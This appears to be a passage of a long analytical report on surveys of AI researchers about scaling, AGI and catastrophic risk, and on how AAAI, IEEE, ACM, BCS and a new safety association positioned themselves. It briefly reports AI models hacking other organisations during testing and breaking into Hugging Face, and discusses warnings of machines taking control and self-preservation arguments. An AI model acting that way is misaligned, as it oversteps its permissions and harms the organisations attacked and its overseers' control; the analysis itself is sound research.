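Respondents also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). According to AAAI's chapter on exaggerated claims, 36 percent chose that subject. The percentages in these chapters therefore describe subgroups of the 475 respondents. In the chapters on embodied AI and exaggeration, AAAI warns that the respondents were self-selected.

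### Scaling, AGI and a halt

The Decoder reported that 76 percent of respondents rated AGI through scaling as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and RTInsights reported that 84 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

Stuart Russell shared the doubts about scaling. He told Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and he compared today's huge networks to "a glorified lookup table". But he and Vincent Conitzer also wrote the AAAI report's warning about machines taking control, so we can't assume that the 76 percent who doubted scaling dismissed that danger.

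Seventy-seven percent of respondents also put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23 percent preferred. Van der Weij took this as a sign that researchers did not agree on AGI as the main goal. The two figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently had to choose one option, even if they wanted both. "Risk" could also mean anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction, so the result doesn't show which risks they had in mind.

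The Decoder and TechSpot both report that 70 percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. Such a halt could have lasted for decades, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed a pause of six months. RTInsights reports that some respondents thought a halt unenforceable. If they are among the 70 percent, some of those opponents might have welcomed a halt that everyone obeyed.

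Both outlets also reported that 82 percent of respondents wanted public authority over any privately developed AGI. TechSpot wrote that they wanted it "publicly owned", while The Decoder wrote "publicly controlled". The difference is large, because a government can control a nuclear power station through inspections and licences without owning it.

The question about a halt is the closest AAAI is known to have come to asking about catastrophic risk, but it is a poor measure of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. A respondent who put the chance of extinction at 20 percent could still oppose a halt because other countries would carry on, and job losses could lead someone who put it at zero to support one.

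### About 160 people on ethics and safety

The people who chose the ethics and safety topic were mostly worried about problems that already existed. Seventy-five percent of them counted misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, 58.75 percent privacy and 49.38 percent responsibility. To make AI safer, 85.5 percent favoured work across disciplines, 74.38 percent education, 71.88 percent technical research and 60.62 percent regulation. A majority (57.86 percent) thought research on AI ethics lacked resources.

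Only one published answer directly concerns the long term. In AAAI's summary, 55.63 percent of respondents thought the community studying short-term ethical problems and the one studying long-term risks should coordinate better. This supports Conitzer and Russell's complaint that the split between the two is artificial, but respondents could favour better coordination and still think the long-term risks are tiny.

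AAAI did not print the number of people who answered these questions, but the decimals in the percentages suggest it was about 160. The figures 58.75, 49.38, 71.88 and 55.63 percent match 94, 79, 115 and 89 people out of 160, and six other percentages in the same summary also fit that total. A total of 320 would fit only if all ten counts happened to be even, which is very unlikely. The remaining two figures, 85.5 and 57.86 percent, fit 136 and 92 out of 159, so one person may have skipped each of those questions.

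If this inference from arithmetic is right, about a third of the 475 respondents answered the ethics and safety questions. That share is plausible because it falls between the 31 percent who chose embodied AI and the 36 percent who chose exaggerated claims. The same method gives an estimate of about 167 people for the chapter on AI agents.

AAAI concluded that the ethics answers showed "a growing consensus" for proactive, well-funded work. A single survey cannot show that a consensus is growing, and people who choose to answer questions about AI ethics are more likely than their colleagues to want such work funded.

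### Why a margin of error does not help

The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 76 percent, the margin is 3.8 percentage points with 475 people and 6.6 points with 160. But the formula assumes random sampling, and AAAI's respondents selected themselves, first by opening the survey and then by picking a topic.

Suppose that a society has 4,000 members and exactly half doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. The doubters are annoyed by the hype, so 15 percent of them answer the survey, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The society receives 300 answers from doubters and 100 from everyone else, and reports that 75 percent of respondents are doubters. The margin-of-error formula gives about 4 points, but the result is off by 25. If the society were twice as large, with the same split and response rates, the margin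 would shrink to 3 points and the result would still be 75 percent.

Alternatively, people excited about AGI may have been keener to answer questions about it, in which case the real share of doubters was higher than 76 percent. AAAI could have learned more by drawing a random sample of members and reminding them until most had replied. It could also have compared the respondents with the whole membership by age, country and field, and adjusted the results, though this corrects only for measured differences.

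The results also contain a small error. AAAI reported that 59 percent of respondents wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, made up of 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed. Those two figures add up to 69 percent, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the second decimal place of the other figures.

On public perception, AAAI reported that 79 percent of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and concluded that a strong portion considered the perception overblown. But respondents who thought the public underestimated AI would also have disagreed. AAAI's reading is probably still right for most of those who disagreed, since 74 percent of respondents also said that hype was driving the direction of research.

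### How journalists changed the question

Respondents rated the prospects of "current AI approaches". Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* kept that wording in its text. Live Science replaced it with "large language models", as The Decoder did in its headline.

In early 2025, current approaches also included image generators, programs that learn games by trial and error, and robots trained in simulations. A respondent might have thought that language models alone would never produce AGI, but that current methods could if companies scaled up robots too. They would have been in the minority on AAAI's question but in the majority on Live Science's version of it.

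The headline about language models is probably still true. If scaling all current approaches is unlikely to work, scaling only one of them is at least as unlikely to. But the journalists' mistake made the respondents' doubts look narrower than they were.

The phrase "dead end", in the headlines of both Live Science and Landymore, is harder to defend. Someone can doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI and still expect language models to contribute to it, or to make a lot of money without reaching it. Tom Dietterich, who contributed to the report, told Live Science that many generative AI start-ups might fail but that some would probably be "wildly successful".

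Live Science also applied the 76 percent to all 475 respondents. Neither it nor The Decoder reported how many had chosen the AGI topic. For the three topics with published shares, between 31 and 55 percent of respondents chose each one. If the AGI topic's share was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Live Science also treated the 79 percent who saw a mismatch between perception and reality as a share of all respondents, though they were probably about 135 people. It attributed their answer to slowing progress and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although AAAI's published question did not ask for reasons.

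### Surveys about catastrophe

Other researchers have asked about catastrophe directly. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who publish on computer processing of human language. Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could consider this plausible but unlikely, so the result doesn't show how probable they thought it was.

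Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for the argument Conitzer and Russell used about self-preservation and resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have read more about them.

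AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys of researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents should therefore include the chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines.

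*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) counts 1,321 answers to that round's extinction question, with a median of 5 percent and a range from 0 to 100 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models but cautioned that their answers probably echo published surveys and so do not count as further expert opinions.

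AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, including AAAI's conference. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

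The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. If slightly fewer had, the median would have fallen below 10 percent, perhaps to 5. The finding that 26 percent gave at least 25 percent is more informative, because it shows that the concern was not confined to a handful of people.

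#### Do these surveys have the same problem?

The AI Impacts surveys also rely on voluntary replies. The response rate was 15 percent in the 2023 round and lower in the next. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 round, suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation.

Dietterich, the former AAAI president, is the one person known to have declined for a related reason. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had read the 2023 questions and decided not to take part. He thought that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything would eventually exist. If many sceptics also declined, the published median is too high.

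AI Impacts reports whom it invited, so readers can calculate the minimum share of invited researchers who hold a given view. In the latest round, about 760 people gave a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment. If every researcher who did not reply would have given a lower figure, the share would be about 4 percent of the people invited. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey alone cannot show how much. AAAI's published account of its method does not give enough information to calculate such a minimum.

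The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. Respondents in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. It is hard to believe that researchers expect a 56-year gap between the two, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. If their dates depend this much on wording, their probabilities of extinction may too.

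The AAAI and AI Impacts results do match on which dangers researchers consider most pressing. In the latest AI Impacts round, 83 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still spend more time worrying about misinformation, which is already happening.

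*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, asked a broader question and got more alarming answers. In this Delphi study, 272 experts rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and could then revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion (which a severe hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The researchers also recruited people who work on the harms of AI, who are probably more worried than most AAAI members.

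The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reported that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The apparent reversal from AAAI's survey, in which 70 percent opposed a halt, may partly reflect the inclusion of slowing down, which is a milder proposal than halting. The poll was also small and followed several weeks of public warnings from people in the industry.

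| Survey | When people answered | Number of people | Question closest to catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language researchers | 2022 | Several hundred | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 for this question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | The same | Median 10% |
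| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475 in the whole survey | Should AGI research halt until it is safe? | 70% opposed |
| Field | By February 2025 | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| Delphi panel | Late 2025 | 272 | Probability of a very costly or deadly event by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 risks |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Could self-improving AI plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 63.7% very or somewhat plausible |

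AAAI and AI Impacts surveyed researchers at around the same time, and some people may have answered both surveys. The 76 percent who doubted scaling therefore came from a research community where many expected machines to outperform people at everything within about 20 years. These views are compatible if researchers expected progress to come from new ideas.

### How the 76 percent has aged

AI systems have improved a great deal since AAAI ran its survey. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Research mathematics is a substantial advance on the Olympiad problems that models could solve in early 2025. But computers can check answers in mathematics,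 which makes it easier to train a model, and proving theorems does not show that a system can do other work, such as running a hospital.

The Decoder's account of the AAAI report listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of AI systems at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which required a long series of steps. They could still be bad at planning in less familiar settings, but the weakness had evidently shrunk.

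Progress on self-improvement is harder to assess. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes. It cautions that such results do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

None of this proves the 76 percent wrong, because they doubted that scaling would produce AGI, not that it would produce better systems. It is also unclear whether scaling caused the improvements. The AI100 panel of 2026 attributed the main advances to it, but many newer models also use more computing power to reason before they answer, which TechSpot described in 2025 as an alternative to scaling. If such a model reached AGI, people who had answered "unlikely" could claim that it had needed a new approach,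 and people who had answered "likely" could claim that it was the old approach with more computing power.

In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes a Nature commentary in which four scholars at its San Diego campus argue that AGI has already arrived. She also mentions a study from March 2025, the month of the AAAI report, in which people talking to GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did real people. Passing as human in a conversation is impressive, but it is much easier than matching people across most cognitive tasks.

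In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4 percent thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Opinion may have moved towards current methods since AAAI's survey, but the two surveys asked different questions and the Cybernews sample is too small to show it convincingly.

How a survey defines AGI may affect its results more than its method does. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3 percent of its respondents said it already existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and in spring 2026 its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming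 it arrives this century. Respondents to AAAI's survey could have had either kind of system in mind when they called AGI unlikely.

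## Did the societies' positions move with those of eminent researchers?

Between 2009 and 2025, several of the best-known AI researchers became more worried about loss of control, while others stayed sceptical. Their societies' official positions changed much less. AAAI's two presidential panels offer the best comparison, because AAAI published both membership lists and seven people served on both panels.

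The difference between the panels' texts has at least three possible explanations. AAAI may have followed its most eminent members as they changed their minds. Its presidents may have appointed different people to the panels, so that the text changed while opinions stayed the same. Or AAAI and the other societies may not have changed their positions, because their members disagree and an official statement needs agreement.

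### Who served on both AAAI panels?

AAAI lists 25 people on the panel of 2008–2009. In its 2025 report, AAAI also lists 25, including Francesca Rossi, who chose the others. These are the seven who appear on both lists:

| Person | 2009 | Between the panels | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich | Member | Wrote on AI risks in 2015; signed the presidents' letter of 2023 | Member |
| Oren Etzioni | Member | Argued in 2016 that no data showed superintelligence was near | Member |
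| Eric Horvitz | Co-chair | Founded AI100; signed the presidents' letter and the statement on extinction | Member |
| Alan Mackworth | Member | Signed the 2015 open letter and the presidents' letter | Chair of the chapter on embodied AI |
| Bart Selman | Co-chair | Signed the pause letter and the presidents' letter | Member |
| Peter Stone | Member | Led the AI100 panel of 2016, which saw no imminent threat | Member |
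| Milind Tambe | Chair of the subgroup on shorter-term challenges | Co-wrote the AI100 report of 2016 | Member |

The other 18 places went to different people. Suppose each panel had voted on whether large-scale loss of control was a serious danger. If all seven returning members had switched from no to yes, and the newcomers had voted as their predecessors did, the yes vote would have risen by 28 percentage points. Replacing 18 sceptics with 18 worried people would have raised it by 72 points without anyone changing their mind. Neither panel reported such a vote, so nobody can calculate the real figures, but new appointments could have changed the result much more than persuasion could.

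Entirely different people were responsible for the relevant text in 2009 and 2025. Horvitz and Selman wrote the 2009 summary, while Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who were not on the earlier panel, chaired the 2025 chapter on ethics and safety. The Future of Life Institute lists both men among the prominent signatories of its pause letter, which came out more than a year before Rossi's panel started work, so their colleagues must have had a fair idea of what they would write.

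Russell had already co-authored the standard AI textbook by 2009, so a lack of prominence does not explain his absence. He may have declined an invitation. AAAI gives no reasons for its choices on either occasion.

The new appointments did not all favour one side. Rodney Brooks, who distrusts bold predictions about AI, joined the 2025 panel. David McAllester, who led the 2009 subgroup on control and disagreed with its reassurance, was not on the 2025 panel.

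AAAI's former presidents provide more continuity than its panels do. Of the nineteen people who signed the 2023 letter that AAAI hosts, seven had been on the 2009 panel and eight were on the 2025 panel. Dietterich, Horvitz, Mackworth and Selman signed the letter and served on both panels. If AAAI's text changed because its leaders changed their minds, the evidence should be in what these four have said and signed.

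### Four former presidents

Selman's change is the easiest to see. In slides from about 2014, he recalled that the 2009 panel had wanted careful study but felt "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel had thought warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", who thought progress was speeding up dramatically.

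He mainly credited machine perception, which was finally starting to work. He also mentioned data collected from large numbers of people, which could help machines learn human concepts, and the engineering teams at Google, Facebook and Baidu, which were larger than any the field had seen. He expected that combining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer".

Selman was less sure about common sense. One of his examples was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A reader has to know that Styrofoam is weak in order to tell that "it" means the table. Language models now handle such sentences easily, which largely resolves one of the main uncertainties on his list.

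These reasons are all about the speed of progress. Selman did not offer a new argument that very capable machines would be dangerous, so the researchers he described may have thought all along that the danger was conceivable and changed their minds only about how soon it might come. He also wrote that they had no consensus on what to do about it. He himself favoured building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

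The 2023 presidents' letter contains a similar idea, that AI can sometimes provide trusted oversight. Selman had therefore held that view for about nine years when he signed the letter, and it was not just a compromise with his fellow presidents. But by also signing the pause letter, he called for immediate action, which the panel he had co-chaired had seen no need for.

It is harder to tell how much Horvitz changed his mind. In 2009 he compared the singularity to the Rapture, in 2014 he thought loss of control was worth studying even if fears of it were unwarranted, and in 2023 he signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He could have signed it without raising his estimate of the danger, if he had decided that a small chance of extinction deserved more attention. He gave no probability in any of these texts.

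Dietterich moved least. He and Horvitz dropped their dismissive sentence about science fiction in 2015, but in 2023 he declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions were slanted towards alarm. He did, however, use his presidential address to recommend a treaty against offensive autonomous weapons. Throughout, he seems to have taken very large harms seriously when he could point to a technology likely to cause them.

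Mackworth has said the least about the danger. In his 2025 chapter he saw no intrinsic obstacle to building robots that match or surpass people, but this is poor evidence of a change, because the 2009 panellists at the Pasadena briefing had also thought human-level AI possible in principle.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

As early as 2015, Russell argued in AAAI's magazine for research on loss of control. His 2025 chapter with Conitzer was more alarming.

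Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. Both signed the statement on extinction at the end of that month.

Bengio and Hinton have since gone further. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI about a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists Bengio as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton as a signatory of the last two. In October 2025 both supported the call to prohibit superintelligence until people can build it safely. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists them among the initial signatories, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

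Other eminent researchers did not join them. Etzioni wrote his 2016 article in reply to alarm about superintelligence, and Brooks was still warning about hype in 2025. Hinton and Bengio shared ACM's Turing Award for 2018 with Yann LeCun, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, so ACM could not follow all its Turing laureates on this question.

Prizes don't do much to settle the disagreement either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won theirs for making neural networks work, so they know unusually well how such systems learn, but they have less insight into whether governments and companies could contain a dangerous one.

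### Checking the explanations against the dates

| Date | What researchers did | What societies or their members published |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | McAllester expected an "AI chain reaction", possibly within decades | AAAI panel: scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control |
| 2015–2017 | Russell argued for research on control; Etzioni argued against alarm | IEEE drafts with a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence |
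| 2019 | No new warning from Hinton or Bengio among the documents compared here | IEEE's first edition, without that chapter |
| Spring and summer 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Selman and Conitzer called for a pause; Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz signed the statement on extinction | AAAI presidents: no mention of extinction; BCS: AI is not an existential threat |
| March 2025 | Russell and Conitzer warned of machines taking control; Brooks warned of hype | AAAI panel: a report containing both chapters |
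| October 2025 | Hinton and Bengio called for a prohibition on superintelligence | ACM's European committee: a brief that discusses loss of control |

#### Following eminent members

The dates fit this explanation poorly outside AAAI. IEEE published its committee's recommendations on superintelligence more than six years before Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, and by then it had left the recommendations out of the first edition. BCS started collecting signatures for its denial eight days after that statement, so it was responding to the eminent researchers by disagreeing with them.

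ACM's European brief appeared in the same month as the call for a prohibition, but work on it must have started well before then. It is about AI agents and European regulation, and it does not propose a ban on building superintelligence.

AAAI's record is a better match. Roughly two years after the letters of 2023, its panel included the warning, and AAAI had recently honoured one of the authors, Stuart Russell. According to Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AAAI's Awards Committee gave him a $25,000 prize partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety". The committee could have done this without sharing his estimate of the danger, but it did recognise the creation of the field as a benefit to humanity, which goes well beyond letting a researcher publish an article.

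#### Appointing different people

New appointments explain the change in AAAI's text more simply. Two people who reported scepticism wrote about loss of control in 2009, and two who had already called for a pause wrote about it in 2025. The text would have changed even if all seven returning members had held the same opinions for 16 years.

This explanation overlaps with the idea that AAAI followed its eminent members, because those members may have affected which new people Rossi chose. She could have appointed 24 researchers who agreed with Brooks, but by 2024 a panel on the future of AI would have looked incomplete without anyone known for work on safety, partly because Russell, Bengio and others had made the subject prominent. They may therefore have influenced AAAI's report without changing the minds of the people already there.

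#### Staying put because members disagree

IEEE discourages official positions on questions without broad consensus, and ACM's US committee also seeks consensus. Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the risk of extinction, so neither body could easily find agreement on it. Selman's remark that researchers had no consensus on what to do is direct evidence of the same problem in about 2014.

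BCS does not fit this explanation well. It published an unqualified claim about a disputed question without reporting a vote of its members, so disagreement does not always keep a society quiet. Disagreement can have that effect when the rules require agreement or when leaders choose to wait for it. ACM's European committee was also able to discuss loss of control, perhaps because it described how the problem could arise without estimating how likely it was.

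No single explanation fits all the societies. AAAI's text changed mainly because of who was appointed, though Selman clearly also changed his mind. Disagreement is a good explanation for why AAAI and IEEE have no official position on extinction, although neither has published evidence that a proposal was defeated.

#### What evidence would help?

The easiest test would be to ask the seven returning members, privately and one at a time, whether they agree with the argument Conitzer and Russell set out, and whether they shared the scepticism of 2009 at the time. People tend to misremember their old opinions, so emails and notes from the Asilomar meeting would be better evidence than interviews. If most of the seven had changed their minds, it would be harder to attribute the new text to appointments alone.

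The list of people Rossi invited would also help. If she invited several outspoken sceptics of AI risk who were too busy to join, the balance of the panel was partly an accident.

For the other societies, the most useful documents would be minutes and rejected drafts. If an IEEE committee wrote a statement on superintelligence and the board voted it down, that would show that disagreement played a part. If nobody ever proposed one, lack of interest would be the more likely reason. IEEE's unfinished chapter on AGI is the obvious place to start, because reviewers' comments might show whether they objected to its content or never read it.

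AAAI could also put the same questions to a random sample of its members every few years. If the share who consider loss of control a serious danger rose from 20 to 60 percent and the council still took no position, the reason would be its procedures or its caution. If the share stayed at 20 percent, a more alarming report from a new panel would show what the panel's members think but very little about the views of AAAI's members as a whole.

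### A new association for safe and ethical AI

While the older societies debated or avoided the subject, some of the most worried researchers helped start another organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It emerged after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, international cooperation on AI was stalling when a steering committee chaired by Russell began work in May 2024. The founders incorporated the association as a non-profit that November, and Russell became its president.

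Its mission is "to ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Russell, the association's president, has long worked on AI whose benefits to people could be mathematically proved, but in AAAI's report he and Conitzer asked whether formal verification might be hopeless for neural networks. The association is therefore committed to a guarantee that its president was not sure anyone could provide with current technology. It also wants enforceable rules that go beyond companies regulating themselves, and such rules would be useful even without a proof of safety.

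#### The first conference

The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. AAAI's report puts attendance at 700, with many more people online. CDAC Network's count of thousands of participants probably includes the online audience. Hinton gave a keynote and Bengio attended, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

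Russell opened the conference by saying that humanity could have a future with safe and ethical AI or one with no AI at all. "We are currently pursuing a third option," he added, as quoted in Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. He compared the situation to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that has to stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place. The comparison shows why he thinks testing a system after release is too late. It also assumes everyone has to board at once, but a government can restrict an AI system to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, at least while that is still possible.

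The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The timing was convenient and may have been deliberate, since governments were about to meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's pledges, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI.

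The Center for AI Policy's representative, who favoured regulation, thought the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety, and wanted the debate to include people who doubted the need for rules. Gathering like-minded people is a weakness if the association hopes to persuade sceptics, but it also explains how the association could produce ten demands in two days. People join the association because they care about safe and ethical AI. AAAI, the ACM and IEEE recruit members for their conferences, journals and professional contacts, so they cannot assume their members agree on other matters.

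The association's funding also sets it apart. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the call for a prohibition, recommended a $1.85 million grant for the association's general support in February 2025 (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and another $1.95 million in July 2026 (a second notice with the same title, 2026). If the association depended on one donor for much of its income, it would have a reason to stay close to that donor's views. The notices do not give the grants' share of the budget, and Russell had been making his argument for years before either grant.

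#### The 2026 meeting

The second conference took place in Paris in February 2026. Maastricht University's *Second annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a record of one participant's attendance, dates it to the 24th and 25th. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to UNESCO House. The German research centre DFKI helped organise a workshop on collaboration between disciplines, according to its *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*.

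AAAI published the papers. A search of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference on AAAI's website returns 58 items, and many have little to do with extinction. One is about which household jobs people would like robots to do, and another is about trying to stop language models from revealing private information.

The most striking paper would have seemed out of place in AAAI's own documents of 2009. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI. All four are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their agreement would work roughly like this:

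1. Governments set limits on training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.
2. They track AI chips and check what the owners are using them for, because the parties do not trust each other.
3. They prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
4. People keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it. They admit that better algorithms could weaken it by letting developers build a dangerous system with less computing power than the limit allows. They see no political will for such an agreement at present. The halt could last for decades, whereas the pause letter asked for six months.

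AAAI did not endorse these papers by publishing them. The association's reviewers had already accepted them, and AAAI Press describes its job as checking that papers meet its standards for layout, file format and metadata. But AAAI was willing to publish the association's proceedings under its own name and on its website. These included a plan to stop companies from training larger models, whereas AAAI's presidents had asked for nothing in 2023 that would do so.

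Russell has also signed outside statements as the association's president. One is a declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, that urges governments to act now on AI. Bengio signed it too, as did Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who are better known for their work on AI's present effects on society. Russell's signature as president does not show that the association's members approved the text.

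#### Does it show that the older societies did not move?

People rarely found an association if an existing one already does what they want. Russell could have tried to persuade AAAI's council to call for enforceable regulation, but he helped build a new body instead. This is some evidence that he did not expect the older societies to act, at least not quickly.

But according to CDAC Network, which does not mention the professional societies in its account, the association was founded because cooperation on AI governance had stalled. The association also combines research with advocacy and includes charities and policy groups as affiliates. AAAI was not set up to do that, so its members could have become much more worried about AI risk and still preferred a separate organisation for that work.

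The association and AAAI also have people in common. Rossi led AAAI's 2025 panel, and CDAC Network lists her as a member of the association's council, which develops its policies. The association therefore can't simply be a group that broke away from AAAI. It has more than 2,000 members, close to AAAI's few thousand, but nobody has published how many people belong to both.

In AAAI's report, Conitzer and Russell welcomed the association as a recognition of what ethics and safety researchers have in common. Russell was the association's president, so their welcome is not independent evidence of AAAI's view. AAAI's decision to publish the association's proceedings is better evidence, and it suggests cooperation.

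### The warnings of 2026

Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July 2026, and Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper in September. Hinton and Bengio had already taken their position three years earlier, so the paper is weak evidence that eminent researchers' views were still changing. The employees' letter is a more interesting test because they work for the companies building the systems, and many have more to lose by speaking out than a retired professor does.

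The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes what else happened that September. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for AI development to slow down. These warnings followed the disclosure that AI models from several companies had hacked other organisations during testing.

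On 21 September Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for international oversight of frontier AI. They wanted countries to set standards, verify compliance and meet when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not explicitly propose slowing down, and neither the United States nor China joined them. The IEEE committee on AGI had made a similar suggestion in 2016, asking laboratories to agree in advance on events that would trigger a special review, but IEEE left it out of its 2019 edition.

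AAAI's presidents and BCS each seem to have reacted to the warnings of 2023 within about two weeks, while Rossi's panel took months. A letter from past presidents could therefore have appeared by October 2026, but a new panel is unlikely to have finished before 2027. If AAAI's council or IEEE's board had no position a few weeks after the September warnings, that would be almost no evidence about which explanation is right.

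The societies' 2026 conference programmes give some idea of how they were handling the subject. The proceedings of AAAI's annual conference (AAAI, 2026) include a special track on alignment. ACM lists both LeCun and Yi Zeng, who signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction, as speakers at its AI summit. Giving both men a platform is a sensible way for ACM to deal with a disagreement among its most eminent members without a vote on who is right.
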